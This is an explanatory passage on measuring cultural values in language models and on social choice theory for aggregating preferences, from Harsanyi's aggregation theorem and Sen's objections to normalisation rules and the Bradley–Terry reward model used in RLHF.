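The best-known result of this kind places models on a map of the world's values. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five OpenAI models the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, and later versions of the study include GPT-4o. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The distance between a model and a country is the straight line between them:

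d = √( (x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)² )

GPT-4o was closest to Finland (distance 0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10) among 107 countries and territories. The other models were also closest to English-speaking or Protestant European countries.

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in each country. For GPT-4o this reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance to Jordan fell to 0.36. But the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. If GPT-4o's default answers had come from knowledge of Finnish values, telling it to answer as a Finn should have changed little. So the match with Finland seems to be partly a coincidence, since some country would be nearest even to a respondent that answered at random.

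Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and small open models from the United States, France and China. The ten models they could place on the map all fell in the self-expression half, including the Chinese ones. Of the other two, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model developed for Arabic, refused to answer the one about national pride.

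Exact positions were much less secure. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units, about GPT-4o's average distance from a country before any prompting. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

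In 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent), the ratio was above 1. This is a good reason not to call one model more Finnish than another. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the models generally lean Western, because the denominator measures differences between models, not between countries. If every model gave almost the same answers, the ratio could be very high even though all those answers were close to Finland's and far from Jordan's.

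All these questions were in English, and Nguyen and Ahmad leave open whether the lean would persist in other languages.

### Three assumptions behind the surveys

Khan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities disappeared when it could choose a neutral option, identified three assumptions behind statements such as "this model has Western values". Stability means the result doesn't depend on trivial details of the test. Extrapolability means a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make a model express a particular culture's views. Khan and colleagues tested all three assumptions on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

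To test stability, they took 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection and changed only the presentation. They listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and asked the models to reply with either a number or the full text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across countries' answers was 0.114. The changes in format often shifted a model's answers by more than that, which is enough to change which country it appears to resemble.

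People's answers also change with the order and number of options. Khan and colleagues had no human answers to the reversed questions, so we can't tell how much of the instability is specific to models. Either way, a claim that a model matches a particular country needs to hold when the order or number of options changes.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability when models compared the cover letters with opposing cultural values. They used 100 pairs of letters for each of six value dimensions from Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures. Rating letters separately instead of side by side significantly shifted the results on three dimensions. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales did so on five, though the effects were small (below 0.09). Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach shifted the results on three, with effects of up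 to 0.37. Khan and colleagues treat these roles as interchangeable, but an applicant and a manager may reasonably want different things from a letter, so the shift between roles is less clearly a fault.

To test extrapolability, they used Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores countries on the same six dimensions. They sorted 65 countries into groups using all six scores, sorted them again using only some of the scores, and measured how well the groupings agreed. Their measure of agreement, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. Agreement was close to chance when they used only a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 when they used most of them.

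This pattern appeared in people's scores as well as in the models' answers, so it isn't a defect of models. Countries with similar attitudes to individualism can differ on uncertainty or self-restraint, so a model that resembles Japan on one dimension may not resemble it on the others. The high agreement at the end is partly automatic, because a grouping based on five of the six scores uses most of the same data as the full grouping.

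Khan and colleagues tested whether models could be steered toward a country's views by telling each model to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The distance between models' and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the distance between the answers of people in different countries. They then used software to improve the prompt automatically, with half the questions as training examples, and the ratio fell to 1.94. Even with the improved prompt, people's answers were on average closer to the answers of people in other countries than to those of a model imitating them.

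Part of this gap may come from comparing single answers with the human figures in this collection, which are national averages. Suppose two countries have averages of 0.45 and 0.55 on a question with four options, which count as 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The averages are 0.1 apart, but every possible answer is at least 0.11 from both. Any citizen would therefore be further from their own country's average than the two averages are from each other, and so would a model that gives one answer to each question. This can hardly explain the whole ratio of 6.14, since a better prompt removed most of the gap, but we would expect a ratio somewhat above 1 even from a person.

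Khan and colleagues accept that the assumptions behind survey-based tests may hold in particular cases. They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and deliberately try to overturn their own results.

### English and Chinese answers

Durmus and colleagues found that translation didn't make a model's answers resemble those of the language's speakers. This is compatible with smaller cultural differences between languages, which Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) reported in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* for OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. The models' answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese than in English. A holistic thinker, for example, attributes a person's behaviour more to circumstances and less to character than an analytic thinker does.

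Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, disputed this. They objected that the original study used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task, and that the original team hadn't released its items or prompts. They wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and tested eight models on them in both languages.

| Experiment | Models whose answers differed significantly by language |
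|---|---|
| Collectivism and belief in change | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 |
| Explaining behaviour by character or circumstances | GPT-4.1, ERNIE 4.5, Qwen3 |
| Accepting invalid arguments with collectivist conclusions | None |
| Expecting relationships to change | GPT-4.1, Kimi K2 |

Sun and Wang conclude that the language of the prompt has a minimal effect and that the original findings reflect particular models and tasks. The second conclusion seems right, since no model showed an effect in every experiment and Gemini, Claude and Grok showed none. The first is harder to accept, because seven of the 32 comparisons (eight models in four experiments) were significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and chance alone would produce only one or two. Two of the seven came from GPT-4.1 and one from ERNIE, which also differed by language in an additional picture task. The re-test therefore gives the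 original findings some support for the two model families the original study covered.

The re-test may also have suppressed some differences. Sun and Wang required the models to give reasons, which can change their answers, as Khan and colleagues found with cover letters. In the second experiment, the models had to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which removes one reason for the answers to differ. Sun and Wang submitted their criticism to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. The journal declined it on the grounds that it neither clarified nor fundamentally challenged the study.

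Finding a difference, or finding none, doesn't show whether the Chinese answers resemble Chinese people's. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this on more recent models in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages and compared the answers with those of people interviewed in the same language. In another version, they also named a country and asked the model how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each version's answers were to people's than the model's English answers with no country named, on a scale from 0 to 1.

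| Model | Local language only | Local language, predicting a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Switching language changed the answers by 0.10 to 0.14 on average, but for three of the four models it moved them slightly further from the answers of that language's speakers. Three years and several generations of models after Durmus and colleagues' experiment, asking a question in a particular language still doesn't bring a model's answer closer to that of its speakers.

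Asking GPT-5.4 to predict people's answers helped more, though it removed only about a fifth of the model's original distance of 0.34 from those answers. The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on trust in institutions. Telling GPT-5.4 to answer as if it were from the country reduced the distance by only 0.031, less than half as much. Models built for a region did no better. When asked to predict answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, Jais-2, a model built for Arabic, moved slightly further from people's answers, while GPT-5.4 moved closer by 0.114.

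### One set of answers for every country

When models answer as people from different countries, their answers vary much less between countries than real people's do. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave Hofstede's survey to ten models in 20 languages and told them to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The averaged results for all 20 countries were close together, and near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension.

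By simple distance, India was the best-matched country. Sukiennik and colleagues call this incidental, because India's real scores happen to be close to the average of all 20 countries. To correct for it, they divide a country's distance from that average by the models' distance from the country:

deviation ratio = (country's distance from the global average) / (models' distance from the country)

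Suppose a country's answers are 20 points from the global average and the models' answers for that country are 10 points off. The ratio is 20 divided by 10, or 2. If the models had given the global average instead, they would have been 20 points off, and the ratio would be 1. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the models did worse than if they had given the global average.

The United States had a ratio of 1.99 and Germany 1.13. Japan, India and Spain were barely above 1, and the other 15 countries were below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. China scored 0.87, although half the models came from Chinese developers.

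The models may hold more information about national differences than they express. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares the distances between countries in three models' internal activations with the distances between those countries' World Values Survey answers. Over 903 pairs of countries, the correlations were 0.34, 0.28 and 0.52 for the three models. Geographical distance had a correlation of only 0.25 with survey distance, and some similarity between the activations and the survey remained after allowing for location. The flattening of national differences may therefore happen partly when a model turns what it has learned into an answer.

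### Matching the average without representing anyone

A model can match a country's average answer exactly without giving any answer that people there gave. Suppose half the people in a country say that religion is "very" important and half say "not at all" important. A model that splits its answers evenly between "rather" and "not very" matches the average but agrees with nobody, while a model that always answers "very" misses the average but agrees with half the population.

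| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all | Similarity to country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | |
| First model | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Second model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The first model has the same average as the country, so a map built from national averages would show a perfect match on this question. It also has the higher similarity score. Yet nobody in the country gives either of its answers, while half of its people agree with the second model. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides disagreement within countries and say it is unclear what a model should do about it.

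Matching the full distribution would fix the problem in the example, but it wouldn't show that the model attributes opinions to the right people. A model could get the proportions right while swapping the views of the religious and secular halves. To check for this, researchers have to compare answers for particular kinds of people.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, compared the answers of six small open models with those of real respondents from 14 countries. Each prompt described a person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. After the researchers trained the models on other respondents' answers, the match improved in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

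After training, the models' answers differed much less between countries. Zhang and colleagues measured the average difference in answers between people from different countries. It was 37.9 for real respondents. For the models, it was between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and between 0.5 and 10.6 afterwards.

This happens naturally when a model is rewarded for matching individuals it can't predict well. Suppose the most common answer to a question about attending religious services is chosen by 39 per cent of people, and the model's description of each person says little about which answer they chose. The model is then right most often if it gives the most common answer for everyone. On an ordered scale with partial credit for near misses, the safest answer is the median. Either strategy raises the score and removes minority opinions.

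Santurkar and colleagues warned against treating such scores as a target, partly because a closer match may be undesirable, for instance when a group holds racist views. Zhang and colleagues' results give another reason. In one version of the training, their Gemma-2 model's representativeness score rose by about two points, but its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, and it gave a Nigerian and a Uruguayan almost identical opinions.

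## Harsanyi's proposal to add up everyone's utilities

Models trained to match survey answers drift towards the middle of people's opinions because the middle scores well, which doesn't show that it is a fair compromise. The economist John Harsanyi argued for a particular compromise, which was to give each person a utility function and choose the option with the highest total utility. He defended this with two arguments, one from 1953 and one from 1955.

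### Choosing a society without knowing your place in it

In his 1953 argument, Harsanyi imagines an observer who must choose between societies and has an equal chance of becoming any member of the one chosen. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he adds that the observer would take on that member's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who dislikes opera must therefore judge an opera lover's life as the opera lover would.

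Harsanyi called preferences formed under this uncertainty ethical, because the observer cannot favour anyone. He distinguished them from subjective preferences and thought a person could hold both. A landowner may fight a land tax because it would cost him money and still think it would make society better.

If the observer's preferences among gambles are orderly, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies, and the value of a society x is the average utility of its n members:

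W(x) = ( u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x) ) / n

When the societies have the same number of members, the one with the highest average also has the highest total. For example, the observer would choose a society where two people have utilities of 9 and 1 over one where both have 4, because the averages are 5 and 4. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment, the "veil of ignorance", to argue that the observer should instead choose the society whose worst-off member does best, which in this example is the second one. This rule is so cautious that someone who applied it to everyday risks would never cross a road, because they might be hit by a car.

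Both verdicts require the observer to decide whether living as Anna with a banana is better than living as Ben with an apple, and Harsanyi's observer also has to decide by how much. So the 1953 argument can be used to combine utilities that are already on a common scale, but it doesn't provide a way to put them on one.

### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 argument does without the imaginary observer. It has three premises:

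- Each person's preferences among gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The social preferences meet them too. By "social preferences" Harsanyi meant one judge's view of what is better for society.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, the social preferences are indifferent as well.

It follows that a weighted sum of the individual utilities represents the social preferences:

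W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c = Σ wᵢuᵢ + c

Here wᵢ is person i's weight and c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. An example shows why, using a town with two residents and four options for its budget.

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Library | 1 | 0 |
| Swimming pool | 0 | 1 |
| Community centre | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Now consider a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the library, a 50 per cent chance of the pool and a 10 per cent chance of nothing. Its expected utility is 0.4 for resident 1 and 0.5 for resident 2, so both are indifferent between the gamble and the community centre. By the third premise, society is indifferent too. By the second, society values the gamble at the average of its prizes, which gives

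W(centre) = 0.4 W(library) + 0.5 W(pool) + 0.1 W(nothing)

If we write c for W(nothing), c + w₁ for W(library) and c + w₂ for W(pool), the right-hand side becomes 0.4w₁ + 0.5w₂ + c, which is the formula in the theorem. The full proof also covers options that no single gamble matches in this way.

The weights are therefore society's own valuations of the library and the pool, measured from doing nothing. The premises don't require them to be positive. A society that disliked giving resident 1 what they want would have a negative w₁, and Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights takes a further assumption. It is enough to assume that society prefers an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects.

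Critics have attacked the premises about society more than the one about individuals. Suppose the town values the library and the pool equally. The theorem then makes society indifferent between building the library outright and tossing a coin to choose between the two, although resident 2 may reasonably feel the coin toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* also mentions an objection to the idea that society should follow unanimous preferences among gambles. People may know best what they like, but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Two neighbours may both want to take a dispute to court because each is sure of winning, but their agreement is a poor reason to think a trial would be good for them.

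### The missing weights

We can't tell how much a person counts from the weight on their utilities unless we know the unit of those utilities. Suppose W = 2u₁ + 3u₂. If we multiply resident 1's utilities by 10 and call the result U₁, we can write the same social ranking as W = 0.2U₁ + 3u₂. Resident 1's weight has fallen from 2 to 0.2, although nobody's preferences have changed and society treats resident 1 exactly as before.

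So the theorem can't settle the dispute between Anna and Ben. The banana had the highest total with their original utilities, the orange did when Anna's were tripled, and the apple did when Ben's were tripled. All three totals satisfy every premise. Someone who already has a complete social ranking can work out the weights from it, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to decide whether the library should rank above the pool.

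Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher who became Harsanyi's main critic, thought this disqualified the result as a foundation for utilitarianism. According to Mongin (1994), Sen wanted a theorem in which people's utilities have an independent meaning and the weights stay the same when the utilities change. One repair is to add anonymity, the condition that swapping two people's utility functions does not change the social ranking. *A welfarist version of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) uses this condition to derive equal weights. But the swap is a fair test only if the two functions use the same unit, so anonymity also requires an assumption about comparability.

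The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a hypothetical AI meant to act on humanity's behalf. It concludes that such an AI should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, for some set of weights. The theorem doesn't specify those weights, so developers would still have to find them.

### Whether the sum is utilitarian

Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism, even if everyone agreed on the weights. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up how well people's lives go, but Harsanyi's numbers come from choices between gambles, and the theorem does not show that they are proportional to well-being.

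Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and everyone's gamble-based utility turned out to be its square root.

| | Well-being of two people | Total | Gamble-based utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 9 and 0 | **9** | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| Policy Y | 4 and 4 | 8 | 2 and 2 | **4** |

Bentham would choose X, but Y has the higher sum under Harsanyi's method. The theorem shows that we can represent the social preferences as a sum of gamble-based utilities. In this example, those utilities are the square roots of people's well-being. Adding them up is a different moral theory from Bentham's because it gives priority to people who are badly off.

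In a 1977 reply quoted by Greaves, Harsanyi argued that Sen was willing to choose policies by adding up gamble-based utilities but refused to call those utilities welfare. Harsanyi described this as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen had already written an imaginary conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could mean if they don't come from gambles, and the other says that they reflect his introspection.

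Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was largely right anyway. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had said what would make one gain in well-being twice as large as another, so the word "well-being" didn't refer to any particular scale. Harsanyi proposed a scale and showed that utilitarianism holds on it, so on this view the dispute is about what "well-being" means.

Harsanyi's reply seems good for choosing policies, because anyone who accepts the premises and gives the two people equal weights on his scale will choose Y, whatever they call the numbers. But Sen's objection still matters for the weights. Giving a unit of Anna's utility the same weight as a unit of Ben's is attractive only if those units measure something that matters equally in both lives, and a shared willingness to gamble may not be such a thing. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) describe how economists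 first acclaimed the theorems as pathbreaking before critics dismissed them as hardly relevant to social ethics.

The theorem also gives no reason to add up utilities like those Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models, unless those utilities predict the models' choices between gambles too.

### Arrow's theorem and what comparisons add

Arrow's 1951 theorem applies when we know only how each person ranks the options, such as a clinic, a school and a road.

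| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Clinic | School | Road |
| Person 2 | School | Road | Clinic |
| Person 3 | Road | Clinic | School |

The clinic beats the school, the school beats the road, and the road beats the clinic, each by two votes to one. Majority voting therefore fails Arrow's condition that a rule must always produce a ranking, and with three or more options every other rule also fails at least one of his conditions. The most important condition here is independence, which requires that society's ranking of two options not depend on how people rank a third.

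In 1970 Sen showed that cardinal utilities don't help on their own, even though they contain more information than rankings. For example, Anna gives the banana 6 and the apple 0, and Ben gives them 5 and 9. Independence allows a rule to use only these four numbers when it compares the two fruits. But Anna's scale is arbitrary, so her 6 could just as well be 0.06 or 600, and the same goes for Ben's. The only information in the four numbers that doesn't depend on the scales is that Anna prefers the banana and Ben the apple. On any scale, Anna's utility for the banana is also 60 per cent of the way from the apple's to the orange's, but independence doesn't allow the rule to use this fact because it involves the orange.

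Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict this result because it concerns a single set of individual preferences, while Arrow and Sen required a rule that works for every possible set.

Sen also showed that comparing utilities between people makes new rules possible. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the options for engineers who design automatic systems for sharing out electricity, water or road space.

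| What we can compare between people | Example of a meaningful statement | What the rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anna's gain from one switch is twice her gain from another | Let one person dictate |
| Levels | Ben with an apple is better off than Anna with a banana | Favour the worst-off person |
| Units | Ben gains more from a switch than Anna loses | Add up utilities, with or without weights |
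| Levels and units | Both of the previous two | Add up utilities and adjust for inequality |

Even if we can compare people's utility levels, a rule need not favour the worst off. It could depend only on the utility of the person in the middle or at the top, unless we add a fairness requirement that excludes such rules. Similarly, if we can compare units of utility, a rule could still give people unequal weights unless we also require anonymity.

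Harsanyi (2008) argues in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and compares people's utility levels must also accept comparisons of their utility units. Suppose we judge that Anna with an orange is exactly as well off as Ben with an apple, and that Anna with an apple is exactly as well off as Ben with an orange. Anna's gain from swapping an apple for an orange must then equal Ben's gain from swapping an orange for an apple. Her gain is 10 on her scale and his is 9 on his, so 10 of her units equal 9 of his. At that exchange rate, the banana has the highest total utility. Arrow's extended sympathy didn't allow utilities to be added because he combined it with ordinal utilities.

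We can also combine utilities without a common unit if we relax independence and let the rule use a fixed benchmark, such as everyone going without. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains over the benchmark. If we triple all of Anna's gains, every product triples, so the ranking stays the same.

Hall and colleagues apply these rules to a power grid that can't accept all the electricity from its customers' solar panels. If losing a kilowatt harms every customer equally, adding up utilities means cutting as little power as possible in total. If the operator can only tell who is worst affected, it should make the largest cut as small as possible. If the harm to each customer is measured on an unknown scale, maximizing the Nash product spreads the cuts so that no customer is shut off entirely.

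Many people seem to like compromises that maximize the Nash product. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked online participants to choose the best compromise between three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, and another would save each group $51. The first has a larger sum (203 against 153) but a smaller product (about 10,000 against 133,000). Across scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product.

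This is weaker evidence against Harsanyi than it looks. Moore and colleagues added up dollars, minutes and years of life, and people may think the hundredth dollar adds less utility than the first. The product ranks options the same way as the sum of logarithms, so a utilitarian who thinks utility rises with the logarithm of money would agree with the participants.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, build this choice of rule into their definition of an aligned AI, which is one that always maximises expected social welfare over time, with later years counting for less. They measure welfare by a formula with one adjustable parameter, q. The formula gives the average utility when q is 1, a version of the Nash product when q is 0, and the utility of the worst-off person as q approaches minus infinity. The right value of q depends mostly on which comparisons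 between people are meaningful, and the definition leaves that question, the hardest one, to whoever sets q. People would report their utilities between a shared minimum and maximum, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer say doesn't make the utilities comparable. But this shared range does determine the result once somebody adds up the reports.

### Equal ranges or equal spreads

Suppose two people report their utilities for five options on a scale from 0 to 1. Person 1 cares only about A. Person 2 likes B best, D and E moderately, and A hardly at all.

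One way to normalise these utilities is to give both people the same range, so that the gap between each person's highest and lowest utility is 1. Their reported utilities already have this range. Another way is to give both people the same standard deviation, which measures how far the utilities typically are from their average. To do this, we divide person 1's utilities by their standard deviation, 0.400, and person 2's by theirs, 0.364.

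| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total, equal ranges | Person 1 ÷ 0.400 | Person 2 ÷ 0.364 | Total, equal standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | **1.05** | 2.50 | 0.14 | 2.64 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.75 | **2.75** |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

A has the highest total if we scale the two people's utilities to have equal ranges, but B does if we scale them to have equal standard deviations. The switch to standard deviations increases person 2's influence relative to person 1's by about 10 per cent, and just over 5 per cent would have been enough to change the result.

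Equal ranges prevent anyone from gaining influence by feeling, or claiming to feel, more strongly than others. Moving from their worst option to their best counts the same for everyone, much as each voter has one vote. The rule is also easy to explain. But it sets each person's scale using only their best and worst options, and it treats someone who would be content with any of the five options as if they cared as much as someone whose livelihood was at stake.

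Scaling everyone's utilities to the same standard deviation takes all the options into account, not only the best and worst. If people's preferences are unrelated, each person then accounts for an equal share of the variation in the total, which is a reasonable meaning for "equal say". With equal ranges, person 1 contributes more variation than person 2. However, equal standard deviations also magnify weak preferences and can greatly favour people with a single concern. On a list of 100 options, someone who loves one and is indifferent among the rest has a gap of about 10 standard deviations between best and worst, compared with about 3.4 for someone whose utilities are evenly spaced.

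Both rules also depend on which options are listed. If we delete D and E, the standard deviations become 0.471 and 0.460, and A beats B by 2.23 to 2.17. Nobody prefers D or E to B, yet removing them changes the winner. An official who wanted B to win could therefore add two versions of a half-hearted compromise to a list of A, B and C.

Equal ranges prevent this trick, but adding an extreme option can still change the result. Suppose someone adds F, which is a disaster for person 1 (−1) and no better than C for person 2 (0). Person 1's range is now 2, so we halve their utilities, and B beats A by 1.00 to 0.55. Similarly, if a list of policies includes a ban on a minority's religion, equal ranges will give less weight to everything else the minority wants. Hall and colleagues give another example, where changing the figures for a third option breaks a tie between the other two.

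These reversals violate Arrow's independence condition, as do reversals under rules such as the Borda count, which scores options by their position in each ranking. Using one fixed reference list for every decision would stop anyone from changing the scale by adding options, but somebody would still have to choose the list. Suppose researchers fitted utilities to people in two countries over the same 500 outcomes, set each country's standard deviation to 1, and added the results. The choice of outcomes would then determine how much each country's preferences counted. If the list contained many outcomes on which one country had strong views, this scaling would reduce that country's influence on everything else.

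### A shared human psychology

Harsanyi wanted to base the unit on facts about people and not on a list of options. In his 2008 entry he writes person i's utility in situation A as

Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ lists everything about a person's genes, education and experience that affects what satisfies them. V stands for the psychological laws that turn these characteristics and a situation into a level of utility, and it is the same for everyone. To decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, we estimate each friend's characteristics and apply our rough knowledge of V.

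This equation is of limited use because it is hard to see how it could be false. If one person felt every pleasure a thousand times more strongly than other people do, as in List's example, we could include the factor of a thousand in R. The claim that everyone shares V therefore rules nothing out until we can tell from observation what R contains.

Harsanyi's first principle is that people who are alike in every observable way have no hidden differences. In the notes to his 1955 paper, he adds a second principle for people who differ observably. If two people differ in some respect, such as sex, but nothing suggests that the difference affects their capacity for satisfaction, we should assume that their capacities are equal. He concedes that this principle is somewhat less convincing, because a hidden difference is less surprising between people who already differ in observable ways. People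 from different cultures differ in language, upbringing and much else, so comparisons between them have to rely on the weaker principle.

Harsanyi expected larger errors when we judge the utilities of people whose social and cultural background is very different from our own. He thought that we can compare ordinary pleasures and calamities reasonably well, but that we can fail with cultural activities. For example, he might never find out whether admirers of some very esoteric abstract art truly enjoyed it or deceived themselves. But he thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases.

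He may be right about policies on malaria or hunger, where the assumption of a shared psychology is most plausible. But cultures also disagree about religion, sexual morality and duties to parents, which are more like the abstract art. Suppose a town is deciding whether to allow a rock festival on a religious fast day. Adding up utilities requires comparing the believers' distress with the fans' pleasure, and people on each side may find the other's feelings hard to imagine. Even if they all share a psychology, nobody knows enough about it to say whose feelings are stronger.

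The economist Yew-Kwang Ng is more optimistic about finding a unit. His *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If we count every such increment equally, the unit no longer depends on the list of options. But if Anna can tell apart 20 steps between her worst and best days and Ben only 10, Anna will count twice as much. She may feel more than Ben does, or she may just be more practised at telling her feelings apart. Using the noise in a language model's choices as a unit raises the same problem.

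### Rival rules as rival units

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (August 2026), Caradonna and Raines ask when it is consistent to treat several people's utilities as if they were in the same unit. They do not use psychology or claim that equal numbers stand for equally strong feelings.

Their unit is a kind of change that we can make to any situation, which they call a virtual commodity. If φₜ(x) is situation x after adding t units of it, the commodity is a unit for the utility function u when

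u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

Several people's utilities are comparable if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them, meaning that the same change adds 1 to each person's utility. Money is the simplest example. Each extra pound can add exactly 1 to utility for people whose enjoyment of everything else doesn't depend on how much money they have. The change could also be a proportional increase in everything a person consumes, or a shift of probability from one outcome to another.

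Choosing a unit fixes each person's utility function except for an added constant. Caradonna and Raines then prove that a planner who compares only differences measured in that unit, treats people alike and otherwise follows Arrow's conditions must add up the utilities. They also explain where the comparisons come from, which Sen's result about comparable units had simply assumed to be meaningful.

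The two normalisations of options A to E correspond to different units of this kind. In both, the unit is each person's gain when a small amount of probability is taken from C and divided between A and B. If 51 per cent of it goes to A, the two people gain equally in their original numbers, and measuring in this unit gives the same result as equal ranges. If 54 per cent goes to A, person 1 gains about 10 per cent more than person 2. The unit is then larger for person 1, so person 1's preferences come out smaller when measured in it, and the result matches equal standard deviations. The winner changes from A to B when A's share of the probability passes 52.6 per cent.

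Caradonna and Raines show that, for people choosing among gambles over sums of money, several well-known rules for combining utilities differ only in the unit they use to measure utility. Harsanyi's weighted sum uses as its unit any shift of probability that everybody welcomes, and the choice of shift determines the weights. If the shift moves probability from the smallest prize to the largest, everyone's utilities have the same range. The Nash product uses a unit that scales every gamble away from the smallest prize, and utilities measured in that unit are logarithms. If the group's preferences are varied enough, these rules and mixtures of them are the only ones with a common unit.

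This partly answers Sen and Weymark, who objected that Harsanyi had no reason to add up gamble-based utilities rather than, say, their squares. In a varied enough group, gamble-based utilities have a common unit, unlike their squares. But the logarithms of those utilities also have a common unit, and adding them up often ranks a different option highest.

Caradonna and Raines also show that money is not automatically a common unit. In their example, three households face a choice between two taxes that raise the same revenue, one on each of two goods. One household has twice the income of the others and spends most of it on the first good. Adding up the households' losses in money, by a standard method, gives a smaller total loss for taxing the second good (1.31 against 1.55). Adding up proportional changes in consumption instead gives a smaller total loss for taxing the first good (0.65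 against 0.88). They show that no common unit could justify the sum of money losses in this case. The proportional unit is consistent, but using it means making the moral judgement that a 1 per cent cut in consumption matters equally to rich and poor.

The theory doesn't determine which unit to choose. Caradonna and Raines write that when several are available, the choice requires further economic or normative considerations, and that different units will generally lead to different social rankings. There may also be no common unit, since it has to be something that everyone wants more of in every situation. If Ben's utilities for the orange, banana and apple were 0, 4 and 10, the exact reverse of Anna's, every gamble that pleased Anna more would please Ben less, and no population that included them both would have a common unit.

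We could get round this by adding something everyone wants, such as money, to the options. Anna and Ben may have opposite tastes in fruit, but both want more money. Their utilities would then measure how much each would pay for a given fruit, and adding them up would favour people who can afford to pay more.

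## Training a model on many people's pooled choices

Companies that train chatbots combine many people's preferences, usually without choosing a common unit of utility. Their main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading AI laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Paid workers (annotators) see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model that gives every response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The annotators may disagree, but the chatbot learns from one set of scores, so the way developers fit the reward model determines whose preferences the chatbot follows.

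### One formula for everyone

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp( r(B) − r(A) ))

Here r is a response's reward. The formula closely resembles the Thurstonian model, but it assumes the same amount of noise for every response. If A and B have equal rewards, the annotator picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the annotator picks A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

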